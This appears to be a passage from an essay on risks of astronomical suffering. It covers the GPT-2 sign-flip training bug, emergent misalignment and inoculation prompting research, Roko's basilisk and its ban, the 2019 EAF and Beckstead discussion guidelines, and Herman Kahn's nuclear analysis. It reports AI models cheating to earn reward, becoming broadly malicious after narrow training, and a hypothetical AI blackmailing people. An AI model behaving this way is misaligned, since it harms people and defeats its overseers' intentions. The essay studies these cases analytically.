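A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which by itself would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was in effect maximising −r − βd, where r is the reward and βd the penalty. This trained it to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to halt training, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production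 line by pulling a cord.

Yudkowsky had described the danger of a flipped sign by December 2017, nearly two years before OpenAI's report. This is a much clearer case of discussion preceding evidence than any in the history of extinction risk, where arguments and technology advanced together. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the warning influenced how the team wrote or checked its code, so the case does not show that the discussion helped.

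The accident makes this kind of catastrophe only slightly more believable. GPT-2 could only write text, and its developers could switch it off. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a LessWrong discussion of the episode, one participant put the chance that a newly trained system with this fault would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million, because such a system would start misbehaving long before it was clever enough to hide it. Another participant lowered an initial estimate of roughly 1 in 3,000 by a factor of ten, but pointed out that the bug had already happened once, at a major AI company.

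A near miss can also happen without a flipped sign. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but the AI gets the design slightly wrong and creates minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. He argues that the risk of a near miss is roughly zero if nobody does alignment research and zero if the research succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. More alignment research could therefore increase this risk for a while, and someone who only counted extinctions would not notice the increase.

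Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering, also offers a rough calculation of when giving an AI that goal would backfire. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. A system that opposes suffering can then remove at most that millionth, but if the sign of its goal were flipped, it would create the maximum possible suffering. If the chance of a flip is greater than about one in a million, building opposition to suffering into the system does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and still thinks that wider concern for suffering is probably good, but he is less sure that anyone should try to specify it in an AI.

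Yudkowsky proposes keeping the design of an AI as far as possible from any design that would aim at a fate worse than death. Early systems should do limited tasks and should not learn human values in full. If people label examples for such a system, they should give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". If a sign error then reversed the system's goals, it could not single out outcomes worse than death. Readers of the Arbital page pointed out that a system that had to choose between extinction and something worse would have no basis for choosing, and that it is hard to see how a machine could learn what people value without also learning what they hate.

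### Minds that nobody counts

Digital minds could also suffer because nobody notices or cares. Daniel worried that the first conscious AI systems might be unable to use language, so their makers could make large numbers of them suffer without knowing it. Tomasik worried about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that resemble the pain mechanisms in our brains closely enough to suffer. A paperclip maximiser might use them to control its workers, or run simulations full of conscious creatures to predict whether aliens would interfere with its factories.

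Someone who studies only extinction will tend to ignore what happens after the last human dies, even if the factories keep running. They may also count a future as a success because humans survive in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so hardly anyone would call this future an existential catastrophe, but the unhappy beings would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by nearly a hundred trillion to one.

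Alignment with human values wouldn't necessarily prevent outcomes worse than death. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that AI systems aligned with our present values might preserve our indifference, perhaps permanently. Most people dislike cruelty to animals, but factory farming continues, and people would probably have even less sympathy for a digital mind without a face or voice.

Precautions against these outcomes are more political than technical. Under Tomasik's bargain, supporters of space colonisation would agree not to create simulations or subroutines that suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a global moratorium on creating artificial systems with experiences of their own. Daniel also gave a toy example of how preventing extinction can differ from preventing suffering. An AI that shut itself down after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction,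 but it would end any suffering that depended on it.

### A very small field

Few people have ever worked on s-risks. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a career guide from about 2022, put the number working explicitly on them at fewer than 50 worldwide. Drescher guessed in 2023 that the number was about a tenth of that working on alignment. Besides the Center on Long-Term Risk, the main organisation is the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies the ethical case for preventing s-risks and practical ways to do so.

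The Center on Long-Term Risk is a British charity that concentrates on AI. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its executive director stepped down in January 2025 and one of his two successors left in August. It was trying to raise $400,000 for its 2026 plans, which included hiring one to three more researchers for its experimental work. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it reported having eight summer fellows and said that "very limited capacity" was holding back its research on safe Pareto improvements.

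Its experiments have been influential for such a small organisation. Staff contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour often becomes malicious in general. They also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training examples explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked. Anthropic found this effective against models cheating to earn their reward and against the wider misalignment that such cheating can cause. Concern about s-risks thus led to a technique that a leading AI company found useful, even if the company cared about it for other reasons.

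The charity has since decided to concentrate on malevolent traits, such as spite and sadism. In 2017 Daniel thought deliberate cruelty accounted for only a tiny part of the danger. The results with real models seem to have raised its priority, which suggests that people can discuss a risk for years and still misjudge its importance.

### Is the subject taboo, or just unpopular?

One participant in Drescher's LessWrong thread reported having "deep psychological trauma related to pain" and avoiding the topic of s-risks out of fear, and guessed that a few alignment researchers avoid it for similar reasons. The participant was describing avoidance rather than a taboo, because nobody was threatening their standing.

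The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks most people flinch from horrific possibilities to some extent. It argues that working towards a utopia is inspiring, while thinking about vast suffering every day is demoralising and may lead to depression. Preventing extinction would also save your own life and your family's, whereas the victims of an s-risk would probably be distant and strange. These reasons are plausible, but they come from people explaining why others don't share their priorities.

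Attitudes to suicide may turn some of this private discomfort into a norm against discussing such outcomes. Saying that a future would be worse than death implies that the people in it would be better off dead, and most people learn to be careful about saying such things. A researcher might therefore feel that the subject is improper even when nobody present is at risk of suicide. This is conjecture, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary distaste.

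The discussion of OpenAI's bug offers better evidence of a social penalty. One participant wanted to warn AI developers about flipped signs. Another replied that a warning would mainly make machine-learning researchers "more likely to think AI risk concerns are crazy", and thought this would outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000. The first conceded that any warning would have to be more "subtle and respectable". People who had been mocked for worrying about extinction had an obvious reason not to bring up something that sounded even stranger. Daniel had similarly wondered in 2017 whether s-risks were "just too weird" to win support, though he was encouraged by how quickly superintelligence had become respectable.

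But people in AI safety have been fairly free to talk about s-risks, apart from explicit restrictions such as a set of guidelines from 2019 and LessWrong's ban on discussing a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. In 2017, Daniel spoke at a conference, and an academic journal published *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which argues that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

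Many people who have considered the subject calmly still give it a low priority, mainly because they think such outcomes are improbable. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, though it openly includes s-risks among the problems it sometimes recommends. It also admits that there has been too little research for anyone to know, so the subject may remain a low priority partly because so few people have studied it.

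Some disagreements about s-risks come from different values, and discussing the risks more frankly would not settle them. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Someone who expects this and weighs the two equally will mostly want to make sure that there is a future. Drescher leans towards suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, and would want roughly ten years of extreme bliss in return for one second of extreme suffering. That is a ratio of about 300 million to one, though Drescher says it is unstable. At that ratio, the suffering in even the optimists' future would outweigh the happiness by about 300 to one.

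Some researchers also believe that alignment work already covers the problem. They are partly right, because a system that reliably did what people intended would be less likely to torture anyone by accident. But partial success at alignment makes both near misses and threats possible, so open discussion of s-risks undermines this explanation more than any other.

Finally, useful work in this area is hard to find. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities here than in its top-priority areas. The Center on Long-Term Risk works partly on identifying which interventions might backfire, and says that promoting safe Pareto improvements in the wrong way could make them less likely. A young researcher who wants a job and a clear project has good reasons to work on something else.

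These reasons would probably have kept the field small even if everyone had felt free to discuss it. AI safety researchers were reluctant to look crazy, but this seems to have affected what they told machine-learning researchers more than what they told one another. The people who first worked out the dangers had not been holding back from discussing them. Tomasik was writing about suffering years before there was much of an AI safety community, and his values led him to look for dangers that others had little reason to look for.

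## What did bans and written rules on discussing extreme suffering achieve?

The people who first developed the idea of s-risks wrote about them freely, but leading members of the same small community twice tried to limit what others said about extreme suffering. In 2010 Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, banned all discussion of one subject on the site, which made the subject famous. In 2019 a charity concerned with s-risks and an official at a large funder wrote a pair of guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future. The effects of these guidelines are harder to see.

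### A threat from the future

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a powerful and well-meaning AI might punish people who had done too little to bring it about. According to *Roko's basilisk* on the Alignment Forum, he meant an AI that would do whatever humanity would want after thinking things through, an ideal Yudkowsky had proposed. He reasoned that such an AI would prevent a great deal of harm, so the sooner it existed the better. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks and didn't give all their spare income to reducing them, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more.

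Roko thought the AI would mainly target people who had considered this argument, since they were the most likely to work out what it would do. If so, just reading the post would put someone in danger. This is why the argument was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem about rational choice, helps explain how an AI could threaten people who lived before it. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays better ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing). But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will do whatever you do. You will get either $10 or $1, so it seems you should cooperate.

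Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes. People who follow it still defect, because their choice doesn't cause their copy's choice. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which the copies cooperate even if they exist in different places or at different times, provided each knows enough about how the other decides.

Roko noticed that the same reasoning might allow blackmail. Suppose Bob is an AI that will exist long after Alice chooses whether to leave it money, and its program will reward her if she did and hurt her if she didn't. If Alice somehow knows the whole program, she knows about the threat and has a reason to pay, even though Bob doesn't exist yet.

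Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, and he wasn't trying to raise money. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recounts his exchange with a commenter who objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute. Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

### Why the threat is probably empty

Most LessWrong users who commented rejected the argument. The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources, because it can't change what they did. This objection is enough for anyone who accepts causal decision theory, which the Alignment Forum describes as the most popular theory among working decision theorists. Most of them would presumably think the argument fails, though this is inferred from their general views rather than their stated opinions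 about the basilisk.

Yudkowsky couldn't rely on that point alone, because he had invented one of the theories under which distant agents can influence each other. In 2014 he described two further obstacles. First, such agents can cooperate only if each knows a great deal about the other, and he thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Second, the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used any resources to carry it out. Since people in the past can't check whether it follows through, they have no good reason to think it would do more than bluff.

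Potential victims can also make threats unprofitable by refusing to give in. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the AI threatens 100 people, gains 10 from each person who gives in, and loses 1 by punishing each person who refuses. If ten people give in, it gains 100 and loses 90, so the threat is worth making. If nine give in, it gains 90 and loses 91, so it would have done better to make no threats. A firm policy of refusing therefore protects other people as well as the person who adopts it. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody had formally worked out how to make agents immune to blackmail, but nobody had shown that agents following theories like Yudkowsky's would give in to it either.

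### What the ban did

Soon after Roko posted, Yudkowsky replied in the comments, partly in capital letters, calling him an idiot and telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He gave as his reasons for removing the post that it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give future superintelligences a reason to carry out threats. Roko had mentioned that someone at Yudkowsky's institute was already having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky then deleted the post with all the comments and banned the subject. The ban lasted until 2015.

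In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version, but had worried that somebody might fix its flaws. He thought it resembled a large class of ideas that could hurt the people who thought about them and benefit no one, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the danger was. He was also indignant that Roko had published the idea despite thinking it might work.

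This explanation fits his original comment fairly well, because he doubted there that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more of a motive to do extremely evil things, so readers had some reason to think he was frightened. He wrote the fuller explanation after four years of ridicule, which could have led him to remember being less alarmed than he was.

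The ban didn't stop the idea from spreading. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added it to an online article about LessWrong and assured readers that the site's members really believed it. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, later published an article on the basilisk. That article remained the main source on the incident for several years because LessWrong users couldn't discuss it on their own site. Its editors thought Roko's argument was meant to promote Yudkowsky's plans for AI, but it was an attack on them. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the popular webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it.

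In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic strip, one user guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had led perhaps a hundred more people to hear of the basilisk. An article in *Slate* followed, so that number must be far too low. Another user suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for the institute and offering one to anyone who accused LessWrong of being terrified.

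Nobody produced good evidence that LessWrong users as a group believed Roko's argument. Critics inferred it from the ban itself, which was reasonable up to a point, since people don't usually suppress an idea they think is harmless. A ban may also alarm members who trust whoever imposes it. One user in the *xkcd* discussion admitted having idealised Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree", and Yudkowsky's anger would have given a reader like that a stronger reason to worry than anything in Roko's post.

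The affair may also have made s-risks harder to discuss, because after 2014 someone who wanted to talk seriously about AI and torture risked reminding listeners of a famous joke. This is conjecture, but a related point on the Alignment Forum is that people who hear several strange ideas at once are more likely to dismiss all of them, and the basilisk combined the ideas of superintelligence and bargaining across time.

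### What would have worked better?

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, insulted him and deleted the post. He regretted giving the impression that he thought Roko was right, and said he would have kept quiet had he known what would follow. He still thought that people should not publish ideas that might harm their readers, and that experts shouldn't even explain why a particular idea of this kind fails, in case somebody finds a way round the objection. He was therefore somewhat reluctant to write his own explanation.

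*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded badly whether or not he thought someone could repair Roko's argument. If he did, he shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If he didn't, or stopped thinking so after some analysis, continuing the ban was a bad way to teach people to handle dangerous information carefully.

Yudkowsky would probably have done best to remove the post quietly at first, message Roko privately, and give people who knew decision theory a few days to look for a version of the argument that worked. If they found none, he could have restored the post with their objections beneath it. One LessWrong user said in 2014 that the post should have been a "teaching moment", and it did raise a serious question for anyone designing an AI, which is how to deal with threats. By 2019 this was a research topic at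 the institute that became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Yudkowsky's worry about publishing refutations deserves some weight when the danger is well established and only a small step is missing. For example, a chemist shouldn't explain which ingredient a failed nerve gas recipe needs. But when an argument's logic frightens people, the refutation is also what relieves their fear. Withholding it left people who had nightmares about the basilisk with a ban but no explanation of why the argument fails.

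Censorship can work. In the discussion below *A few misconceptions*, the commenter Houshalter pointed out that we hear only about the bans that fail. He said that a bot on a Reddit technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. If someone had quietly deleted a more dangerous post than Roko's from LessWrong in 2010, hardly anyone would know. The basilisk case shows that an angry ban on something many people have already read is likely to fail, but according to the Alignment Forum, the case is too unusual to support strong conclusions.

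### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) ran the Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its staff had spent years arguing that the future might contain vast suffering, and they worried about what a reader might do after being convinced. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, identified three beliefs that they thought likely to lead to harm in combination, and called the combination NNT:

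- **Negative future.** On its present course, civilisation will probably produce more that is bad than good.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** You should always do whatever has the best expected results by your own calculation, even if it breaks ordinary moral rules and most other people object.
- **Taking ideas seriously.** You should treat your beliefs and goals literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

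Someone who holds only the first belief may be gloomy and do nothing about it. Someone who holds only the other two may give away most of their salary. But a person who holds all three might conclude that ending humanity would be a good deed, and that nobody else's disagreement is a reason to hold back. Vollmer and colleagues said that this wouldn't necessarily lead to harmful action, though it would greatly increase the risk. They knew of no actual case of wrongful aggression, so they were taking a precaution. (Whether people with such beliefs have since turned to violence is a separate question.)

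They were already discouraging the second belief, and they regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism that they didn't want to discourage in general. So they proposed to advocate the first belief less.

Withholding an essay affects many more people than the few it is meant to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that an essay persuades 1,000 people that the future will be bad on balance, and that ten of them already hold the other two beliefs. Withholding it stops those ten from completing the combination, but also keeps the argument from 990 others who might have used it to think more clearly about the future. Arguing against naive unilateralism, if it worked, would stop the same ten without keeping the essay from anyone. Vollmer and colleagues wanted to do both because they expected some people to become naive unilateralists despite their best efforts. If one of the ten could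 kill a great many people, withholding the essay could be justified.

They also gave reasons of self-interest. They argued that an attempt to cause extinction would most likely fail or backfire and might increase suffering. Even a suspicion that their community favoured such attempts could shut them out of work on AI alignment and put off donors and recruits. They feared becoming "a despised group", the phrase Tomasik had used in 2011. They hoped careful communication would lead to joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people and better access to large donors.

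### Four rules for writers

The guidelines covered every kind of public communication, from personal blogs and social media to scholarly publications.

The first rule was to minimise the chance that readers would contemplate causing extinction. Writers should ask whether anyone could conclude that it was a good idea, including people who heard a garbled version of the argument second-hand. Vollmer and colleagues thought a text especially risky if it praised attempts to increase the risk of extinction, drew attention to the option of destroying the world or suggested a method. They advised writers to reconsider publishing a text if one of these was its main point. In general they recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Researchers could share other material in private documents, and EAF said that it had successfully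 raised awareness of s-risks in this way.

Circulating a paper privately keeps its argument away from unstable strangers while letting colleagues criticise it. But those colleagues are mostly people the writer already knows. An economist or philosopher outside the network, who might have found a mistake or supplied a missing step, won't know the paper exists.

Under the second rule, anyone who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, mention how widely accepted those arguments are among effective altruists. The guidelines suggested particular works to cite. They also said that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, and that the case for their work depends mainly on strong moral assumptions or on how few people do it.

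Third, writers should promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values, and acknowledge that preventing extinction is another way to improve the future. Fourth, they should describe suffering graphically only when it is essential to the point, and add context, because such descriptions can provoke rash decisions and make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Under this rule, Daniel would have had to consider whether the *Black Mirror* scene that opened his 2017 talk was essential, though he could have argued that it was.

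Separately, Vollmer and colleagues said anyone who committed or advocated serious violence in the name of doing good was unwelcome in their community. They asked people to report such behaviour, and to tell Vollmer if anyone was even seriously discussing it. They said discussion alone was not grounds for exclusion and promised to respect confidentiality. Even so, a philosophy student with a question about killing might reasonably have decided to ask it elsewhere.

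Under the written rules, writers who couldn't resolve a conflict between honesty and cooperation were to "side with honesty". This protects someone who is asked directly whether the future will be bad. It does less for readers who never think to ask, because a writer can leave out a gloomy forecast without saying anything false. Soares complained that AI experts make the same kind of omission when they speak to politicians.

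### The other side of the bargain

Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-making organisation, wrote a companion document for people mainly concerned with extinction. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) asked them to admit that even if humanity survives, the future may turn out badly and could contain great suffering. He gave causes such as failures of AI alignment and conflict between AI systems. He also asked writers not to leave readers thinking that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a priority, is only about preventing extinction.

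He also asked them to state assumptions that people focused on suffering might reject, such as that the existence of many happy generations is very valuable, or that future lives will be good on average. He asked them to consider mentioning ways to reduce astronomical harms when addressing a receptive audience, and put this request in bold because it mattered especially to EAF. For major works, he suggested they consider asking someone familiar with s-risks for comments.

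The influential endorsers included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy itself, as well as Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill. Beckstead's guidelines therefore advised a larger and better-known group to say more about how bad the future might be, while the other document advised some people to say less. For that larger group, the guidelines were an attempt to end a silence by agreement, without waiting for one brave person to speak first.

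Beckstead limited this concession. Like Vollmer and colleagues, he told writers to put truth before cooperation. He didn't want them to treat an idea as more plausible than they thought it was, or to discuss a hypothesis they thought too unlikely to mention. A writer who thought s-risks were far-fetched could therefore follow the guidelines while barely mentioning s-risks.

### Knutsson's objections

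Stefan Torges, one of EAF's directors, sent both documents to Simon Knutsson on 18 July 2019, when they were private. Knutsson was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked for the Foundational Research Institute. He refused to endorse them, asked the institute to remove him from its website, and criticised the arrangement publicly that October. Knutsson (2019) objected above all that influential people were shaping a public debate without telling the public.

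Knutsson had personal reasons to be alarmed. A journal had just accepted his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which responds to a criticism of pessimistic ethics. Critics often say that people who care only about reducing suffering should want to destroy the world. Knutsson argued that traditional utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, face a similar problem, because they would have to kill everyone if they could replace us with happier beings. The guidelines link to his paper on the same page as their advice about risky content. In July Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter.

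Knutsson describes two other interventions. After he mentioned a philosophy professor's seminar on whether human extinction might be good overall, Torges contacted the professor. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said and accepts that a warning about extremists would have been fine. Jonas Vollmer told Knutsson that Vollmer himself might have discouraged someone from posting about a related thought experiment on the EA Forum if the post had been framed in terms of destroying the world. The forum post appeared, and the journal still accepted Knutsson's paper despite the request to revise it. These incidents show an organisation trying to influence what people outside it published, but they don't show that it suppressed any work.

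He also thought the demands in the two documents were uneven. EAF advised pessimists to cite their opponents, including Beckstead's doctoral dissertation and several texts by his colleagues. A commenter on the foundation's annual review argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning it. EAF asked its side to present the moral arguments against giving suffering priority, but Beckstead didn't ask the other side to present the moral arguments for it.

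Vollmer replied that both documents included requests that people acknowledge moral uncertainty and represent their own views honestly. He thought that balanced arguments would also persuade more effective altruists to adopt suffering-focused ethics. The commenter then accepted that the exchange might be fair after all, since Beckstead had asked people to discuss practical dangers that they might otherwise have ignored. That seems to describe the exchange correctly, but the two sides may have gained different kinds of things. EAF gained attention for s-risks and gave up some advocacy of the moral views that had led people to study them.

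Knutsson's doubts about the motive have some merit. A naive unilateralist who takes ideas literally is still dangerous if they believe the future will be astronomically good rather than bad, because almost any crime could seem justified to protect such a future. Beckstead recognised part of this. He warned about naive consequentialism, took the same stand against violence, and recommended work on the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic member of a group to act when the others would hold back. But he didn't ask writers to stop saying that the future could be wonderful.

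### The million-dollar grant

The most serious charge concerns a grant of $1,000,000 over two years that Open Philanthropy awarded EAF in July 2019. Beckstead was one of the two officials who investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* reports these facts and explains that the funder had been "ambivalent" about EAF's work. Open Philanthropy thought that speculative work focused on suffering "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage approaches that emphasised aims shared by people with different values.

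In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation confirmed that it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead. It said it expected its own set to increase interest in s-risks among major funders, and gave this grant as an example. Torges had told Knutsson in July that the "coordinated effort" meant doing less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks, but that the foundation had already been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book.

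Nobody has shown that the grant depended on the guidelines. Knutsson says he gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that the grant might not have been made without them, and that someone told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. He inferred that Beckstead had influenced the passages discouraging pessimism, and speculated that Beckstead might have wanted to suppress a rival moral view. Knutsson quotes the September version of EAF's text, which postdates the grant. He suspects that EAF had softened the July version in response to his criticism, but EAF wouldn't give him that version.

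Knutsson (2019) reports that he asked both organisations directly. Torges first told him he couldn't share further information, and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson twice that it had nothing to add to the grant page. These refusals don't establish that there was a condition, because an organisation may decline to answer a hostile critic for many reasons. But they count slightly in Knutsson's favour, because a denial would have been easy if there had been nothing to disclose.

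EAF also appears to have begun changing before the grant. It said that over the previous four years it had sought feedback from other effective altruists and, as a result, had done less public moral advocacy and more research. Since 2011, Tomasik had been recommending cooperation with people who wanted to colonise space. The fear of violence and the wish for cooperation were therefore probably sincere, even if the prospect of funding made them more persuasive.

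An explicit condition might not have made much practical difference. Even without one, a charity that wants money from a funder it knows dislikes careless pessimism has a reason to be careful. The public page disclosed the funder's general preference but didn't mention the guidelines, so someone who read only that page and EAF's essays wouldn't have learned that there were written recommendations about which conclusions to leave out.

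EAF published its guidelines in December 2019, two months after Knutsson's criticism. It admitted that it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically. Openness about the bargain helped EAF's reputation with at least one reader, the commenter who questioned the bargain's balance. The commenter had at first thought EAF made a one-sided compromise in return for grants, but said the bargain looked like a pretty good deal after learning from the annual review that Beckstead had written guidelines too.

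### Forbidding a subject and advising on it

The guidelines were better designed than the ban. Vollmer and colleagues gave reasons that people could dispute, allowed exceptions, and promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and drop them if necessary. Yudkowsky set no date for reviewing his ban, and users who thought it mistaken couldn't fully explain why without breaking it. The guidelines were also mostly advice, though Knutsson understood them to be binding on people EAF employed or funded.

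Yet the guidelines could have hidden more than the ban. The ban covered one thought experiment, and someone who never heard of it missed little. EAF's guidelines discouraged people from arguing publicly that the future may be bad on balance. If that is true, preventing extinction could do more harm than good unless people also make the future better. A field whose members hear mostly one side of this question may put its money and talent in the wrong place for decades.

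It is hard to tell whether the guidelines prevented any harm. EAF knew of no violence beforehand, so a lack of violence afterward wouldn't show that the guidelines worked, and no one can count the essays that people decided not to write. The benefits to the foundation are easier to see but hard to attribute to the guidelines. For example, in May 2019, two months before Knutsson saw either document, 21 researchers from places such as DeepMind and OpenAI attended the foundation's workshop on preventing bad outcomes from AI, and Torges credited Beckstead with inviting some of the participants.

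In both cases, secrecy caused much of the damage. LessWrong's critics knew that Yudkowsky had banned a subject but not why, and assumed that his readers were terrified of it. Knutsson knew about the guidelines and the grant but couldn't find out how they were connected, and suspected that a funder was paying for silence. Moderators have to keep instructions for making a weapon secret, but EAF could have published its guidelines on the first day without revealing anything dangerous.

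## What did open study of nuclear war reveal?

The study of nuclear war offers better evidence of what frankness achieves than EAF's guidelines do, because Herman Kahn, one of the field's best-known analysts, was notoriously frank. Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he asked how many people different wars would kill, how long the survivors would need to rebuild, and whether they would envy the dead.

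### Counting the dead

People generally believed that an all-out nuclear war would mean mutual annihilation. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, had already disputed this, arguing that such a war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but still limited. His book included a table of possible outcomes for the United States, ranging from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Nicoll, in *Courtship Doctrine*, summarises the reasoning that if outcomes differ this much, a government should compare them and choose policies that make the less terrible ones more likely.

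Kahn expected most survivors of a nuclear war, and their descendants, to be able to live normal and happy lives in a sadder world, and he did not think the survivors would envy the dead. He also put numbers on harms that others preferred to leave vague. For example, he suggested that American leaders might accept a high risk of an extra 1% of children being born deformed if the alternative was giving up Europe to the Soviet Union.

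People talked about nuclear war all the time, but there was a taboo on saying that some nuclear wars would be much less bad than others, and Kahn broke it. Robert Ayres worked at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded after leaving RAND. In *Environmental Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1965), Ayres explained that many scientists believed fear of near annihilation helped to prevent war, so making the threat look less stark seemed to some of them "almost like treason against humanity". Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, lost standing for making the future sound too dangerous.

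James Newman, who wrote popular books on mathematics, attacked Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in *Scientific American* in 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed or the book was a hoax in bad taste. Kahn offered the magazine a reply called "Thinking About the Unthinkable". The editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned it down and said he would rather think about how to prevent nuclear war.

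Kahn used the title for his next book, in 1962, where he argued that refusing to look at a danger does not reduce it. In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, he wrote that nuclear war might seem unthinkable, immoral or insane, "but it is not impossible". He compared his critics to respectable Victorians, whose refusal to discuss forced prostitution had helped the trade last.

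Kahn was right that silence doesn't by itself make a war less likely. But planning to survive a war might make leaders more willing to fight one, even if every figure in his table was correct. Newman's ridicule did little to show this. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project, was fairer. In *Agonising Misappraisal*, Peierls (1961) granted that people refuse to think about unpleasant facts and wrote that one therefore picks up Kahn's book hoping for enlightenment, though, as the title suggests, he didn't find it.

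Kahn's optimism also relied heavily on civil defence, such as shelters and evacuation. Shuttleworth remarked in *Closed System* that if everyone moved to the Moon first, a nuclear war on Earth would cause very few casualties.

### What changed, and who changed it

If an enemy can destroy a country's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, both sides have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Kahn pressed this point in public and also warned about accidental war. American governments acted on both problems. They put missiles in submarines and underground silos, and fitted many weapons with locks that prevent their use without a code.

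Kahn had little to do with these improvements. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and others at RAND showed the Air Force how vulnerable its overseas bomber bases were. The Navy began developing its Polaris submarine missiles in 1956, and the first submarine to carry them went on patrol the year Kahn's book came out. Another RAND analyst, Fred Iklé, led a 1958 study of accidental and unauthorised explosions that recommended safeguards of this kind. These people worked in secret, and their colleagues did not think less of them for discussing how a war might start. The improvements came more from specialists talking frankly to each other than from anyone breaking a public taboo.

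Kahn reached people who would never see a classified report. His book *On Thermonuclear War* sold 30,000 copies in hardcover, according to WordDisk's article on it. In it he imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically kill everyone if the Soviet Union attacked, to show that a deterrent can be too deadly, since nobody could accept the result if it failed. Stanley Kubrick put the machine into his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. The film probably made more people think about accidental war than Kahn's books did. Kahn also wanted a large civil defence programme, but the United States never built one on the scale he wanted.

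Frank public analysis could not correct mistakes in secret information. According to Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*, officials told President Kennedy in 1961 that the Soviet Union had as many as 1,000 intercontinental missiles in operation, when it actually had four.

Kahn's work therefore does better on the avoidance test than on the consequence test. His table of outcomes also left out a factor, so many of its recovery times could be far too short.

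### The smoke from burning cities

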